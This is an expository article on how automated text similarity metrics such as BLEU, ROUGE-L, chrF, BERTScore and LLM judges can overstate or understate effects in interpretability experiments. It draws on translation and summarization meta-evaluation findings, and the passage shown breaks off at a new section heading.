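# When automated text similarity metrics mislead interpretability experiments

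## Text similarity scores and where interpretability uses them

A text similarity metric takes two texts and returns a number for how alike they are. Usually one text is the reference, and the metric compares the other, called the candidate, with it. Researchers in machine translation and summarization built the best-known metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, in the early 2000s to grade a system's output without paying people to read it. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, now use these metrics for a purpose their inventors did not have in mind. Many interpretability experiments end with two texts, and the experimenter wants to know whether they mean the same thing. An automatic score is cheaper than human judgment, but it can make the effect under study look larger or smaller than it is.

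The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says the field aims to understand the mechanisms behind neural networks' capabilities, partly for the science and partly to gain more assurance about how AI systems will behave. Much of the work on language models addresses two questions, both posed in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025): what information about the input does the model's internal state contain, and how does that information influence the output? The internal state consists of activations. An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position, where a token is a word or part of a word. People can't read these vectors directly, so researchers need ways to turn them into something a person can check.

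To learn how information influences the output, researchers can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations during generation and observing what changes. They often build that vector from the difference between activations on contrasting prompts, as *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes. Attribution instead assigns each part of the prompt a share of the responsibility for the output. To learn what an activation contains, researchers can use an activation verbalizer, a language model that takes an activation from another model, often a copy of itself, and describes it in words. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two early methods, insert the activation into an unmodified model, while LatentQA and Activation Oracles train the verbalizer for the task. In the natural language autoencoders that *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarizes, a second model has to reconstruct the activation from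 the description. This check needs no reference text, but most other experiments do.

### Five designs that end in a text comparison

| Design | The two texts | Claim the score should support |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded text against a reference | A verbalizer's description of an activation; the source text or a known answer | The activation contains this information |
| Changed output against unchanged output | The model's output with steering; its output without | The intervention changed the model's behaviour |
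| Output before and after removing part of a prompt | The output for the full prompt; the output for the shortened one | The removed part was responsible for the output |
| Answer against a gold answer | The model's answer; an answer known to be right | The model got this question right, or wrong |
| Explanation against explanation | A generated explanation; one from a person or another method | The generated explanation is a good one |

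*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) is a typical case of scoring decoded text. The verbalizer receives a question and an activation but never the source text, and the study uses four similarity metrics to compare its answers with reference answers. Similarity scores have a more technical role in attribution. Most attribution methods need a single number to attribute, so the experimenter picks a scalarizer, a function that turns the generated text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) tries several scalarizers and plots how far BERTScore, among other measures, falls as it removes the most important tokens from the prompt.

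One method in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) labels an answer positive when its BERTScore against the gold answer reaches a cutoff τ, and negative otherwise. A detector of wrong answers trained on these labels also learns from the answers the cutoff mislabels. Similarity scores are also used to evaluate explanations. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) built a system that flags AI-generated images and describes the visual evidence, and they scored its descriptions by their similarity to reference explanations.

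A high similarity score supports the claim in studies that use decoded text, gold answers or explanations, while a low score usually supports it in studies of steering and prompt removal. The same fault in a metric can therefore overstate the evidence in one kind of study and understate it in the other.

### Counting shared words and characters

An overlap metric counts the words, word sequences or characters that two texts share. We can compare three such metrics by using each to score three candidates against the reference "The drug is safe for children". The first candidate adds "not" before "safe", which makes it wrong. The other two are correct. One is the paraphrase "Kids can take this medicine safely", and the other is the wordier "The text states that the drug is safe for children".

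BLEU is the oldest of the three. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed it for machine translation at IBM. It works with n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words, and begins with precision: what share of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference? A plain count is easy to fool. The candidate "the the the the the the the" has a perfect single-word precision against "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore clips each count at the number of times the n-gram occurs in the reference (with several references, in whichever contains it most often), and the precision drops to 2/7. In general,

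$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}\big)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in candidate}}$$

where *g* runs over the distinct n-grams in the candidate. Precision alone would reward very short candidates, so BLEU multiplies by a brevity penalty. With *c* the candidate's length and *r* the reference's,

$$BP = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}\qquad\quad \text{BLEU} = BP\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

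With the usual settings of *N* = 4 and a weight of 1/4 for each precision, the second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

Papineni and colleagues knew this and expected it to be extremely rare, because they pooled the counts over a whole test corpus before dividing. They also wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgment only on average over a corpus, and that scores on single sentences will often differ from it. In later terms, they built BLEU to compare averages over all of a system's outputs (the system level), not to judge single texts (the segment level). Interpretability experiments often score single short texts. The negated drug sentence has precisions of 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 0/4 for runs of one to four words. Its BLEU-4 is 0 because no four-word run survives the added "not". Smoothing, a common fix, adds one to the numerator and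 the denominator for n-grams longer than one word, which raises the score to 0.50.

A BLEU of 1 is also out of reach in practice. On a test corpus of about 500 sentences, Papineni and colleagues found that a human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four. These are ceiling scores, meaning the scores of texts known to be good. Without a ceiling score, a reader cannot tell whether 0.25 is poor or excellent.

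ROUGE-L comes from summarization, where Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, presented it as one of a family of measures. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two texts: the longest list of words that occur in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of *m* words and a candidate of *n* words,

$$R = \frac{LCS}{m},\qquad P = \frac{LCS}{n},\qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

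With β = 1, the common choice today, *F* is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall *R* and precision *P*. All six words of the drug reference survive in order in the negated version, so R = 6/6, P = 6/7 and F1 = 12/13, or 0.92. The summarization contests of Lin's day set β so high that only recall counted, and by that version the negated sentence is perfect. The paraphrase shares no word with the reference and scores 0. (Many ROUGE programs can reduce words to their stems first. "Safely" then matches "safe", and the score rises to 1/6.)

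Lin's own example shows the same weakness. Against "police killed the gunman", the candidate "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. Lin counts this in ROUGE-L's favour because an older variant, which counts two-word sequences, gives both candidates the same score. But reversing who killed whom lowers the ROUGE-L score by only 0.25 more than changing the tense does.

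Maja Popović's chrF, from 2015, counts runs of characters. It averages precision and recall over character n-grams, usually of length one to six with spaces ignored, and combines the two averages:

$$\text{chrF}_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{chrP}\cdot\text{chrR}}{\beta^2\,\text{chrP}+\text{chrR}}$$

chrF usually sets β to 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. Related word forms get partial credit, so the paraphrase gets some for the "safe" in "safely". chrF++ also counts matching single words and word pairs.

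| Candidate (reference: "The drug is safe for children") | BLEU-4, unsmoothed | ROUGE-L F1 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe for children | 0 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Kids can take this medicine safely | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| The text states that the drug is safe for children | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

*All texts in lower case.*

BLEU and ROUGE-L disagree sharply about the negated sentence, but neither score reflects the change in meaning. BLEU returns 0 because the sentence is short and the extra word falls in the middle, and it would also return 0 if the extra word were "quite". A study using unsmoothed BLEU might therefore appear to detect the error, but the paraphrase also scores 0.

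### Comparing vectors

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, set out to fix the treatment of paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", they point out, BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matching with a comparison of vectors. An encoder, a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa that reads text without generating any, assigns each token a vector that depends on the words around it. The metric then takes the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token and matches greedily: each token pairs with its most similar token in the other text, even if another token has already paired with that one. With all vectors scaled to length 1, reference tokens $x_i$ and candidate tokens $\hat{x}_j$ give

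$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j,\qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j,\qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An optional weighting gives rare words more influence than common ones.

BERTScore can in principle range from −1 to 1, but even unrelated sentences score high because the encoder's vectors all point in broadly similar directions. Zhang and colleagues correct for this with baseline rescaling. For each language and encoder, they averaged the scores of a million pairs of random sentences from the web to get a baseline *b*, then replaced each score *s* with $(s-b)/(1-b)$. This makes the scores easier to read without changing their ranking. The documentation of the *bert-score 0.3.13* package gives an English example with an F1 of 0.959 raw and 0.759 rescaled, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. A reported "BERTScore of 0.80" may therefore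 be a close match or worse than the average random pair, depending on whether it was rescaled, which papers do not always mention. Rescaled scores can also fall below zero. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, SelfIE's descriptions of one model's activations averaged −0.20.

The negated drug sentence should still score high under greedy matching, because it contains every word of the reference and only "not" has no counterpart there. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) found in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* that BERTScore and related metrics are substantially sensitive to word overlap, even though they compare vectors.

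Embedding similarity is coarser. The encoder assigns one vector to each whole text, *u* and *v*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The usefulness of a similarity score depends mostly on the quality of the vectors being compared. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) averages BERT's token vectors and fine-tunes the network on about a million sentence pairs so that the averages become comparable. Without the fine-tuning, averaged BERT vectors tracked human similarity ratings less well than averages of much older, context-free word vectors. A methods section that reports "cosine similarity" is therefore incomplete unless it names the encoder. Averaging can also dilute the effect of a single "not", which is only one token among many. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists negated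 sentences among the cases that embedding-based metrics may treat as similar.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

An entailment model answers a narrower question than "how alike are these?" It takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. Given the drug reference as premise, a working model should call the negated sentence a contradiction and give the paraphrase a fair probability of entailment. For longer texts, one can score sentence by sentence and aggregate, as the method SummaC does according to *WeCheck* (2022). In its simplest form, for a source *A* and a candidate *B*,

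$$E(A,B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\ \max_{a\in A}\ P(\text{entailment}\mid a,b)$$

so that each candidate sentence gets credit for the source sentence that supports it best. The score has a direction. "An award ceremony was held" follows from any detailed report of the ceremony and would score near 1, although nearly all the detail is missing. A study that claims equivalence has to run the model both ways. Researchers developed these scores to test whether generated text is faithful to its source, and *TRUE* (2022) checks them example by example against human labels, which is closer to the way an interpretability experiment would use them than a comparison of system averages is.

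An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or classify a text. The experimenter gives the judge both texts and a question ("Does the second text state the same facts as the first? Answer yes or no"), and the reply is the score. This lets the experimenter ask about exactly the property in the study's claim. However, the score also depends on the prompt wording and the choice of judge, and judges have biases, for instance towards longer answers.

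*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses an evaluation that is far from plain text similarity. After an activation is decoded into text, a separate model is given only that text and answers two questions, one about the gist and one about a detail. A judge then grades the answers against the source. The paper also reports a simple rule-based check, the F1 overlap between the proper nouns and numbers in the decoded text and those in the source. This is still an overlap metric, but it covers only the words where a verbalizer's inventions do the most damage.

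### Four ways a score misleads

Metric validity is the degree to which a metric's scores track the property a study makes claims about. It can fail when even unrelated texts score above zero, or when the scores miss a change in meaning, shift too much with a change in wording, or reflect a confound.

The floor score is the score a metric returns when the information or intervention under study is absent, and readers tend to assume that it is zero. In *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024), generated descriptions of code had a median BERTScore of 84.33 out of 100 against their own references, and 75.03 against references for other pieces of code. Reading 84 as "mostly right" badly overstates the result. The nine-point gap is easy to underestimate, though, because only 25 points lie above the floor and the gap covers more than a third of them. Giakoumoglou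 and colleagues measured a floor of this kind directly. Their explanation writer scored 72.1 with the detector's guidance for the right image and 68.9 with guidance from other images. It still saw the right image in both cases, so 68.9 is the floor for the guidance and not for the whole system. In steering and prompt-removal studies, a high floor makes the effect look smaller than it is. If unrelated sentences score 0.83, an intervention that replaces an output with unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.17.

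ROUGE-L is insensitive to the change of meaning in the negated drug sentence. This insensitivity overstates the result when the finding is a high score. In an example from activation verbalization given by Zhao and colleagues, the source text reports that the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards took place on March 9, 2002, with Carl Reiner as host. A decoded text that copies the sentence but names another host has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.89, while the vague but true "an award ceremony was held" has 0.09. When the finding is a change, the metric understates it. Steering that flips a model's advice from "safe" to "not safe" would lower the score by only 0.08. The risk is greatest when right and wrong texts follow the same template and differ only in a name, a number or a "not".

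A metric can also make the opposite error and give a low score to text that keeps the meaning but changes the wording. A verbalizer that recovers the content of an activation in different words from the reference then scores low, and the study understates what the activation contains. In a steering experiment, this error overstates the effect, because sampling varies the phrasing of the same answer from run to run, and two outputs can score far below 1 with no intervention. The problem is worst for long free-form text with a single reference and mildest for dates and other answers with one standard form. A metric can be both oversensitive to wording and insensitive to meaning, as ROUGE-L is on the drug sentences, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

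A confound arises when the two conditions differ in length, format or fluency and that difference changes the score. Opening with "the text states that" lowered a correct drug sentence's ROUGE-L score by a quarter. A verbalizer that starts every answer this way would score lower than one that has learned the references' style, even if both extracted the same information. Training does teach style. When *Universal Activation Verbalizer* removed the activation but kept the fine-tuned decoder, performance on classification-type questions was still well above that of the untuned decoder. Training can also change length. In one of Zhao and colleagues' configurations, four rounds of preference training raised the average output from 27 words to 49, and the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases from 0.6% to 28.4%. A longer text has more chances to contain the reference's words, so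 a recall-based score would tend to favour the later model for its length alone, while a precision-based score would tend to penalise the padding. A confound can overstate or understate any of the five kinds of claim, depending on which condition it favours. Unlike a floor that both conditions share, it can also produce a difference where none exists, and a larger sample will make that difference look more certain.

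## What translation and summarization research found about the metrics

Testing a metric for these faults requires comparing its scores with human judgments, which machine translation researchers have done more than anyone else. Since the late 2000s, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest in which people rate the output of many translation systems and the organisers measure how closely each metric's scores follow the ratings. Summarization researchers have run similar studies on a smaller scale. A paper that justifies BLEU or BERTScore by its "correlation with human judgment" usually relies on this work, so it matters which correlation these researchers measured.

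### Segment level and system level

Validating a translation metric starts with collecting human ratings of translations. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) describes how WMT did this in 2019. Annotators moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how adequately a translation conveyed the meaning of the source or a reference. The organisers standardised each annotator's scores, because some people are harsher than others, then averaged the ratings for each system, which typically received 1,500 to 2,500. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 most annotators also marked the errors in a translation, and scored it on a scale from 0% ("broken") to 100% ("perfect").

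The researchers then correlate the ratings with the metric's scores. The usual measure, Pearson's *r*, is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation, 0 for none and −1 for a reversed one. Let $m_{sk}$ be the metric's score for system *s* on text *k*, and $h_{sk}$ the human score. One can correlate the scores of single texts, or first average over all of a system's texts:

$$r_{\text{segment}}=\operatorname{corr}(m_{sk},\,h_{sk}),\qquad r_{\text{system}}=\operatorname{corr}(\bar m_{s},\,\bar h_{s})$$

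An invented metric illustrates how far apart the two can be. Suppose the systems' average quality varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, single translations vary around their system's average by 15, and the metric adds a random error of 40 to the true quality of each translation. With *n* = 1,000 texts per system and perfectly accurate human ratings,

$$r_{\text{segment}}=\sqrt{\frac{5^2+15^2}{5^2+15^2+40^2}}\approx 0.37,\qquad r_{\text{system}}=\sqrt{\frac{5^2+15^2/n}{5^2+(15^2+40^2)/n}}\approx 0.97$$

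If all these quantities follow a bell curve, the metric puts about 92% of system pairs in the right order, but only about 62% of randomly drawn pairs of single translations. A researcher who decodes 1,000 activations with each of several verbalizers could use such a metric to rank the verbalizers, but not to decide which of the 1,000 descriptions are right. Readers could not tell this from a correlation of 0.97 reported in the methods section.

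The calculation also assumes the error is random. If the metric penalises one system's phrasing in every text, averaging does not remove the penalty.

### The same metric on different systems

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued in 2006 that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Part of their evidence came from rule-based systems, which translate with hand-written grammars and dictionaries and tend to get low BLEU scores even when people rate them well. In a 2018 review of BLEU's validity, Ehud Reiter tracked the metric through ten years of WMT contests in translating between English and German. BLEU hardly changed in that time, but its correlation with human scores changed every year and was low for most of 2006 to 2012. Mathur and colleagues suggest that strong rule-based entries may explain the years of low correlation. By 2016 few rule-based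 systems remained, and people mostly preferred the statistical ones.

Reiter examined 284 correlations from 34 papers. He concluded that they support BLEU as a diagnostic tool for developing translation systems, but not its use outside machine translation, on individual texts, or for testing scientific hypotheses. Researchers who score decoded activations with BLEU in an interpretability experiment are usually using it in all three of these unsupported ways.

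A correlation can also be high because of one or two very bad systems. Mathur and colleagues recomputed the WMT 2019 correlations without such outliers. They identified them from the human scores *s* alone, since removing the systems on which metric and people disagree would have removed the evidence against the metric. A system counts as an outlier if |*z*| exceeds 2.5, where

$$z=\frac{s-\operatorname{median}(s)}{1.483\times\operatorname{median}\,|s-\operatorname{median}(s)|}$$

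Outliers distort the mean and standard deviation, so the median is used instead. The table gives Pearson's *r* before and after removing the outliers. YiSi-1 compares contextual word vectors, much as BERTScore does, and YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source sentence instead of a reference.

| Metric | English–German: all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | English–Kazakh: all 11 systems | Without 2 outliers | Gujarati–English: all 11 systems | Without 1 outlier |
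|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

YiSi-2 is the extreme case. On English–German it looks nearly as good as BLEU, but only because it gives one terrible system a low score. Its scores for the other systems are unrelated to the human ones. Quoting only the figure that leaves out the bad system can also mislead. On Gujarati, most metrics scored the bad system too high, and removing it hides that mistake.

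Interpretability experiments can easily contain an outlier of this kind. For example, a sweep over steering strengths often ends at a setting where the model repeats one word endlessly. If a researcher checks a metric against human ratings across the whole sweep, that last setting alone can produce a high correlation, even if the metric is useless at the moderate strengths the paper is about.

Small samples also make a metric's correlation with human judgments unreliable. For German–English, BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 on the top four, which include three of the same systems. A correlation over four experimental conditions is therefore almost worthless as evidence for or against a metric.

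### How large a difference people notice

Most papers compare two systems, and a correlation computed over twenty systems doesn't measure how reliable a single comparison is. Mathur and colleagues therefore checked whether each of 1,362 pairs of systems differed significantly in metric score and in human ratings. When the BLEU difference was significant but under 3 points, the human ratings showed no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. For BLEU differences of 3 to 5 points, the share was about a quarter. When the BLEU difference was not significant, annotators still preferred one of the systems in half of the pairs. Most papers published at the time claimed gains of 1 to 2 BLEU points, and annotators confirmed gains of that size about half the time.

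More than half of each metric's mistakes were also shared by all five metrics in the comparison. When a paper reports that BLEU, chrF and an embedding-based score agree, this is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures.

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) evaluates metrics mainly by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs for which the metric and human annotators agree on the better system. It uses 2.3 million human judgments of sentences from 4,380 systems. WMT used pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi et al., 2024) examines how many points apart two systems must score on each metric before people notice a difference.

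Lavie and colleagues used the 2025 data to estimate how large a difference in metric scores must be to predict a significant difference in human scores. They tested whether the human scores differed significantly for every pair of systems, then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of a significant human difference from the size of the metric difference. Their threshold was the metric difference at which that chance reaches 80%. They repeated the analysis with significance tests on the metric's own scores and got a very different threshold.

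| Metric | Difference at which the metric's own scores probably differ significantly | Difference at which human scores probably differ significantly |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF (0 to 100) | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| BERTScore (0 to 1) | 0.0029 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

*"Probably" means with a predicted chance of 80%. The figures pool 14 language pairs.*

A BERTScore difference of 0.005 would usually be statistically significant but would usually not correspond to a difference people can see. Significance means only that the difference would probably recur in a fresh sample of texts, not that the metric measures the right thing. Lavie and colleagues warn against using these thresholds in place of significance tests or human evaluation. Interpretability researchers have a further reason for caution, because the thresholds apply to averages over a translation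 test set, and the BERTScore threshold depends on the encoder (XLM-RoBERTa here) and on whether the scores were rescaled.

### Summarization

The original evidence for ROUGE was narrow. Oliva and colleagues tabulate how the inventors of each metric first tested it, and they list ROUGE and BLEU as validated only at the system level and BERTScore at both levels. Later researchers reached different conclusions about which version of ROUGE is best. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, was the weakest variant on a set of news summaries in 2013 and the strongest on a different dataset in 2017. ROUGE-3 did better on summaries of scientific articles. These results are compatible if the best variant depends on the texts, but in that case a recommendation based on one kind of text has to be checked before it is applied to another.

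Bhandari and colleagues found in 2020 that this dependence goes beyond ROUGE. As Oliva and colleagues recount, the metrics agreed with human judgment better on documents that are easy to summarize, and worse as the summaries moved away from the wording of the source. The best metric also varied by dataset. The weaker agreement on reworded summaries is a problem for anyone scoring an activation verbalizer, because a verbalizer describes content in its own words.

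In *SummEval*, by Fabbri and colleagues (2021), annotators rated each summary separately for coherence, factual consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, and the study compared 14 metrics with each set of ratings. Saying that a metric "correlates with human judgment" doesn't specify which of these judgments it tracks. For a claim about what an activation contains, consistency is the closest match of the four, and a metric valued mainly for tracking fluency would be of little help.

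Deutsch and colleagues (2021) resampled the systems and documents to put confidence intervals around these published correlations, and the intervals were wide. In 2022 they considered only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differ by as little as they do in a typical paper. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment on those pairs was near zero. This parallels the finding about small BLEU gains in translation, though ROUGE may still be useful when the gap in scores is large. Other work in Oliva and colleagues' review similarly found that automatic metrics are better at identifying poor systems than at separating medium ones from good ones.

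The choice of references also affects how well a metric's scores match ratings. ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness ratings improved when researchers replaced a news dataset's standard reference summaries with new ones by freelance writers, although the metric and the summaries being tested stayed the same.

### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The 2025 contest covered 16 language pairs, about 20 translation systems for each, and 48 automatic metrics, including 12 general-purpose LLMs with a standard prompt. The system-level measure was soft pairwise accuracy, which refines pairwise accuracy by also comparing how certain the metric's ranking and the annotators' ranking are for each pair of systems. At the segment level, Lavie and colleagues took two translations of the same text and checked whether the metric's scores and the annotator's scores favored the same one, or both showed a tie.

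The organisers of the 2026 round subtitled their findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan Team's report on its own translation models, reproduces some of the results for eight translation directions. The segment-level measure is new, so the two segment-level columns below cannot be compared with each other. It correlates the difference between two translations' metric scores with the difference between their human scores.

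| Automatic rater | 2025, system level | 2025, segment level (accuracy) | 2026, system level | 2026, segment level (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| TASER (OpenAI o3), with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 | – | – |
| TASER (OpenAI o3), no reference | 0.833 | 0.499 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no reference | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
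| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22, trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 | – | – |

In 2025 the LLM judges led at the system level, while chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 ranked highest at the segment level. The segment-level result surprised the organisers, who give the unusually difficult, paragraph-length sources and the wide range of languages as possible reasons. The lack of a reference translation for the general-purpose judges may also have contributed. TASER, which uses a reasoning model, gained five points of segment-level accuracy when it had one.

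The organisers' control, in the last row, matters more than the ranking. It scores the translation without using the source or the reference, so it cannot check whether the meaning is right. It still agreed with the annotator on 49.4% of pairs, slightly more than GPT-4.1 and only six points less than chrF. A metric can therefore achieve much of the accuracy measured on single texts in this test by scoring only how well the text reads.

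By 2026, a strong LLM judge led at both the segment level (single texts) and the system level, with a wide margin at the segment level. But this lead depended on the judge. One built on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.510 at the segment level and 0.884 at the system level, below chrF on both. At the system level, chrF was only 0.034 behind Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Segment-level correlations are low partly because the human scores are too noisy for any metric to correlate with them perfectly. In a separate test in *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for one translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. On average, an annotator agreed with the experts' preferred translation in only 54.7% of pairs, even though the experts had reached their verdict by revising the annotators' scores. Validating a metric on single texts therefore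 requires several raters per text, or a question with a clearer answer than "how good is this?"

### What learned metrics still miss

The finding by Kaster and colleagues that BERTScore is sensitive to word overlap comes from a regression. They predicted a metric's score for two texts from separate measures of how alike the texts are in meaning, syntax, word forms and shared words:

$$\text{score}\approx a\cdot\text{meaning}+b\cdot\text{syntax}+c\cdot\text{word forms}+d\cdot\text{shared words}$$

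A metric that measured only meaning would have values of *b*, *c* and *d* close to zero. BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT all reflected every factor to some degree.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) provides a real counterpart to the negated drug sentence. A meta-analysis draws a conclusion from the pooled results of many medical studies. For each of 81 published meta-analyses, Ha and colleagues gave language models the title and the abstracts of the underlying studies, and asked for the conclusion. They then repeated the test with the factual claims in every abstract negated. The models wrote fluent conclusions that followed the false evidence, without flagging any problem. Three LLM judges graded each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one, and BERTScore compared the same texts.

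| Model | BERTScore, true abstracts | BERTScore, negated abstracts | LLM judges, true abstracts | LLM judges, negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
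| Qwen3 8B DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

For five of the seven models, the conclusions based on negated evidence have the higher BERTScore. With standard errors of about 0.01, none of these differences is meaningful, so BERTScore fails to detect a change that cuts the judges' grades by more than half. The scores are averages over 81 texts, so random error on single texts does not explain this failure, and more data would not fix it.

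In a third condition, the models saw only the title and had to rely on what they already knew. Their BERTScores were between 0.830 and 0.850, nearly the same as when they had the evidence from the abstracts. Yet the judges rated the conclusions written with evidence higher for every model, by 0.09 to 0.81 points. A researcher who compared a verbalizer's BERTScores with and without an activation would be running the same kind of experiment, and could conclude from a similar result that the activation contained no information.

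Ha and colleagues compared the LLM judges' grades with those of nine annotators with medical or biological training on 20 of the meta-analyses, and found correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 and little average bias. Agreement on individual conclusions was much looser. In one of the better cases, 95% of the differences between the human and LLM grades fell between −1.18 and +1.46 on a five-point scale. The panel is good enough to establish that the negated conclusions are worse on average, but experts could still give a 3 to a conclusion that it graded 2. The comparison also left out the negated condition, so the evidence that the judges are right there is indirect, though they seem unlikely to be wrong by enough to close the gap.

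### What carries over to interpretability

This research suggests that simple metrics such as chrF are more reliable than their reputation when the differences are large, each condition has many texts, and the texts come from one domain and have a similar style. Some interpretability experiments meet these conditions. Suppose a researcher uses one verbalizer to decode activations from every layer of a model, on the same thousand prompts, to find out where some information first appears. The verbalizer's typical phrasing is roughly the same at every layer, so its effect on the scores largely cancels out when layers are compared. If chrF rises steeply between two layers, the researcher can reasonably trust the increase. chrF also takes almost no compute and always gives the same score for the same texts, which an LLM judge may not. In the 2025 contest, it beat COMET-22, a metric trained on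 human ratings, at both levels.

Comparing two verbalizers with different training is less safe because a difference in BLEU may reflect their writing styles, as with the rule-based and statistical translation systems. The same applies to comparing steered and unsteered output if steering changes the model's tone as well as its opinions.

The correlation coefficients from WMT do not carry over to interpretability experiments. WMT annotators rated the quality of mostly fluent translations, all attempts at the same task. An interpretability experiment may have to score a list of disconnected phrases or a few words, and its claim may be about one fact in that text. The nearest thing to damaged text in the 2025 data is a set of translations that annotators scored below 10 out of 100, many in the wrong language or script. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could pick these out, using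 the cutoff that gave the best F1 score in hindsight. The results for English to Serbian contradict the usual claim that automatic metrics at least catch the worst translations. A second human annotator reached an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, BERTScore 50% and chrF 17%.

The references also differ, because professional translators wrote the WMT references from scratch for evaluation, while interpretability experiments often use whatever text is available, such as the passage that produced the activation or the model's own earlier output. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. In the first, people had rated the references above every system's output, and in the second, they had rated the references in the middle of the range. The system-level agreement of BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 was 0.15 to 0.16 lower in the second group. The groups contain different languages, so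 the references may not explain the whole drop, but several LLM judges that used no reference did better in the second group. Even a mediocre reference translation translates the right sentence, so a source passage is a much worse reference for a one-line description of its gist. Translation research has no figure for how much worse the metrics perform with that kind of reference.

Some interpretability systems are trained on the same kind of score that is later used to evaluate them. Translation has the same problem, since some teams tune their systems to raise a particular metric. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that had probably been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BERTScore's barely changed. COMET-22 had been less reliable on systems tuned to score well on it. They advise translation researchers not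 to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. The same rule should apply to a verbalizer trained with a similarity score as its reward.

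## Scoring text decoded from activations

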